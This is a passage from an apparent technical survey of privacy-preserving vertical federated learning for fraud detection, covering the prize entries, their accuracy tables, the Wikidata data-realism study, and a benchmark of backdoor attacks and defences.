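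The team that shared first prize in the UK kept vertical training but reduced it to two parties. *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) adds another company, the collector, to stand in for all the banks. Each bank uses private set intersection to check whether its account details match the network's. It then applies randomised response to its flags and sends them to the collector with the results of the check, identifying each payment only by a random identifier. The network and the collector train with FATE's SecureBoost, and the network holds the labels and the key.

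Randomised response works poorly for a flag that is almost always zero, as it does for labels of rare events, because the zeros flipped to ones can outnumber the real ones. Abadi and colleagues found that even slightly raising the chance of flipping a zero to a one clearly harmed the model.

Each bank learns which of its customers appear in the network's data, and the collector can count the payments between any two banks. The random identifiers hide the customers from the collector, but the network knows which payment each identifier belongs to. If the collector and the network shared their data, only the noise would protect the flags.

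The banks work independently, so if one fails to reply, the others can continue. Abadi and colleagues contrast this with the masked protocol by Qiu and colleagues, which fails if a message is missing and would require 1,225 shared keys for fifty banks.

Training Starlit on about four million payments took 1.1 hours with ten shallow trees and gave an average precision of 0.47. Slightly deeper trees raised the precision to 0.65 in almost the same time. Starlit's team did not tune its features or settings for accuracy, so the gap between its result and Scarlet Pets' does not measure the accuracy lost to Starlit's privacy protection.

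### How the entries compared

Visa Research tried a third approach, which NIST summarises. The network computes two possible model updates for every payment, one for a normal flag and one for an abnormal flag. A secure computation with the bank selects the right one without revealing the flag, and an aggregator adds noise. The number of updates doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature, so ten features would need 1,024 per payment.

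Asif and colleagues compared four entries on pooled data and in three federated tests with different numbers of banks:

| Team | Pooled data | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Pets | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.894 |
| PPMLHuskies | 0.980 | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| ILLIDAN Lab | 0.446 | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| Visa Research | 0.795 | 0.522 | 0.512 | 0.458 |

The two most accurate teams used joint computation to work out extra features for the model. The other two combined the parties' data during training and did much worse. The scores come from the winning team's own article. Its third federated result differs from the public leaderboard, a difference the team attributes to a fault in the competition platform.

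The entries' accuracy was easier to establish than their privacy. The winning red team, from ETH Zurich, focused on recovering the banks' flags and reported attacks that worked on many designs with near-perfect accuracy. NIST does not identify the entries that failed, and Asif and colleagues say the organisers chose not to disclose the details of the tests.

The governments followed the competition with practical guidance. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023) announced articles on federated learning in general, covering threat models, the prize solutions and resources for beginners.

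### Does research use realistic data?

Most vertical protocols assume that the companies can match their records exactly. To find out how often this is possible, Wu and colleagues used 100,000 databases built from Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia. They drew 1,000 databases at a time, treated each as a company, and examined every pair that shared a column directly or through a chain of other databases. They also checked which situations 23 published vertical methods could handle:

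| What two databases have in common | Share of pairs | Methods that handle it |
|---|---|---|
| No columns | 25.4% | 0 |
| Columns, but no identical records | 70.9% | 2 |
| Some identical records | 3.5% | 6 |
| All records | 0.2% | 23 |

The 0.2% probably understates how often ordinary protocols would work. Companies choose partners because they expect to share customers, whereas Wikidata databases cover unrelated subjects and their tables average only 118 rows. Companies whose customers only partly overlap can also use private set intersection to find the shared customers and train on those alone.

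The first row of the table does correspond to real cases, though. Wu and colleagues describe a bank and a bitcoin company that want to detect money laundering together but cannot match anonymous wallets to customers. Privacy law can also prevent matching. In Singapore, for example, clinics may not share identifiable patient data for research without consent.

Researchers also tend to divide features evenly, as Yao and colleagues did when they tested their reconstruction attack. In two-thirds of the Wikidata pairs, one database had less than half as many columns as the other. Only nine of the 23 methods accounted for this imbalance.

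Artificial test data can distort the measured risks as well. Zhao and colleagues ran nine backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and on five datasets with a natural division between parties, such as readings from different sensors. They gave every attack the same model settings. The table shows how often three of the attacks forced the answer that the attacker wanted:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite images | Human activity | Heart recordings | Vehicles | Web images |
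|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackSplitVFL | 88% | 100% | 72% | 99% | 88% | 82% |
| LMP | 92% | 69% | 36% | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| VILLAIN | 10% | 15% | 0% | 26% | 41% | 55% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attacks are much less effective than earlier papers implied. VILLAIN also cut the joint model's accuracy on the activity data from 62.9% to 12.4%, which any label party would notice. BackSplitVFL is an exception, with a success rate of at least 72% on every dataset, but the attacker must know several records with the target label. The attacker's embeddings are also unusually large, so a simple size check can expose the attack.

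All four defences designed specifically for vertical federated learning need a set of embeddings known to be clean, which a label party that suspects its partner is unlikely to have.
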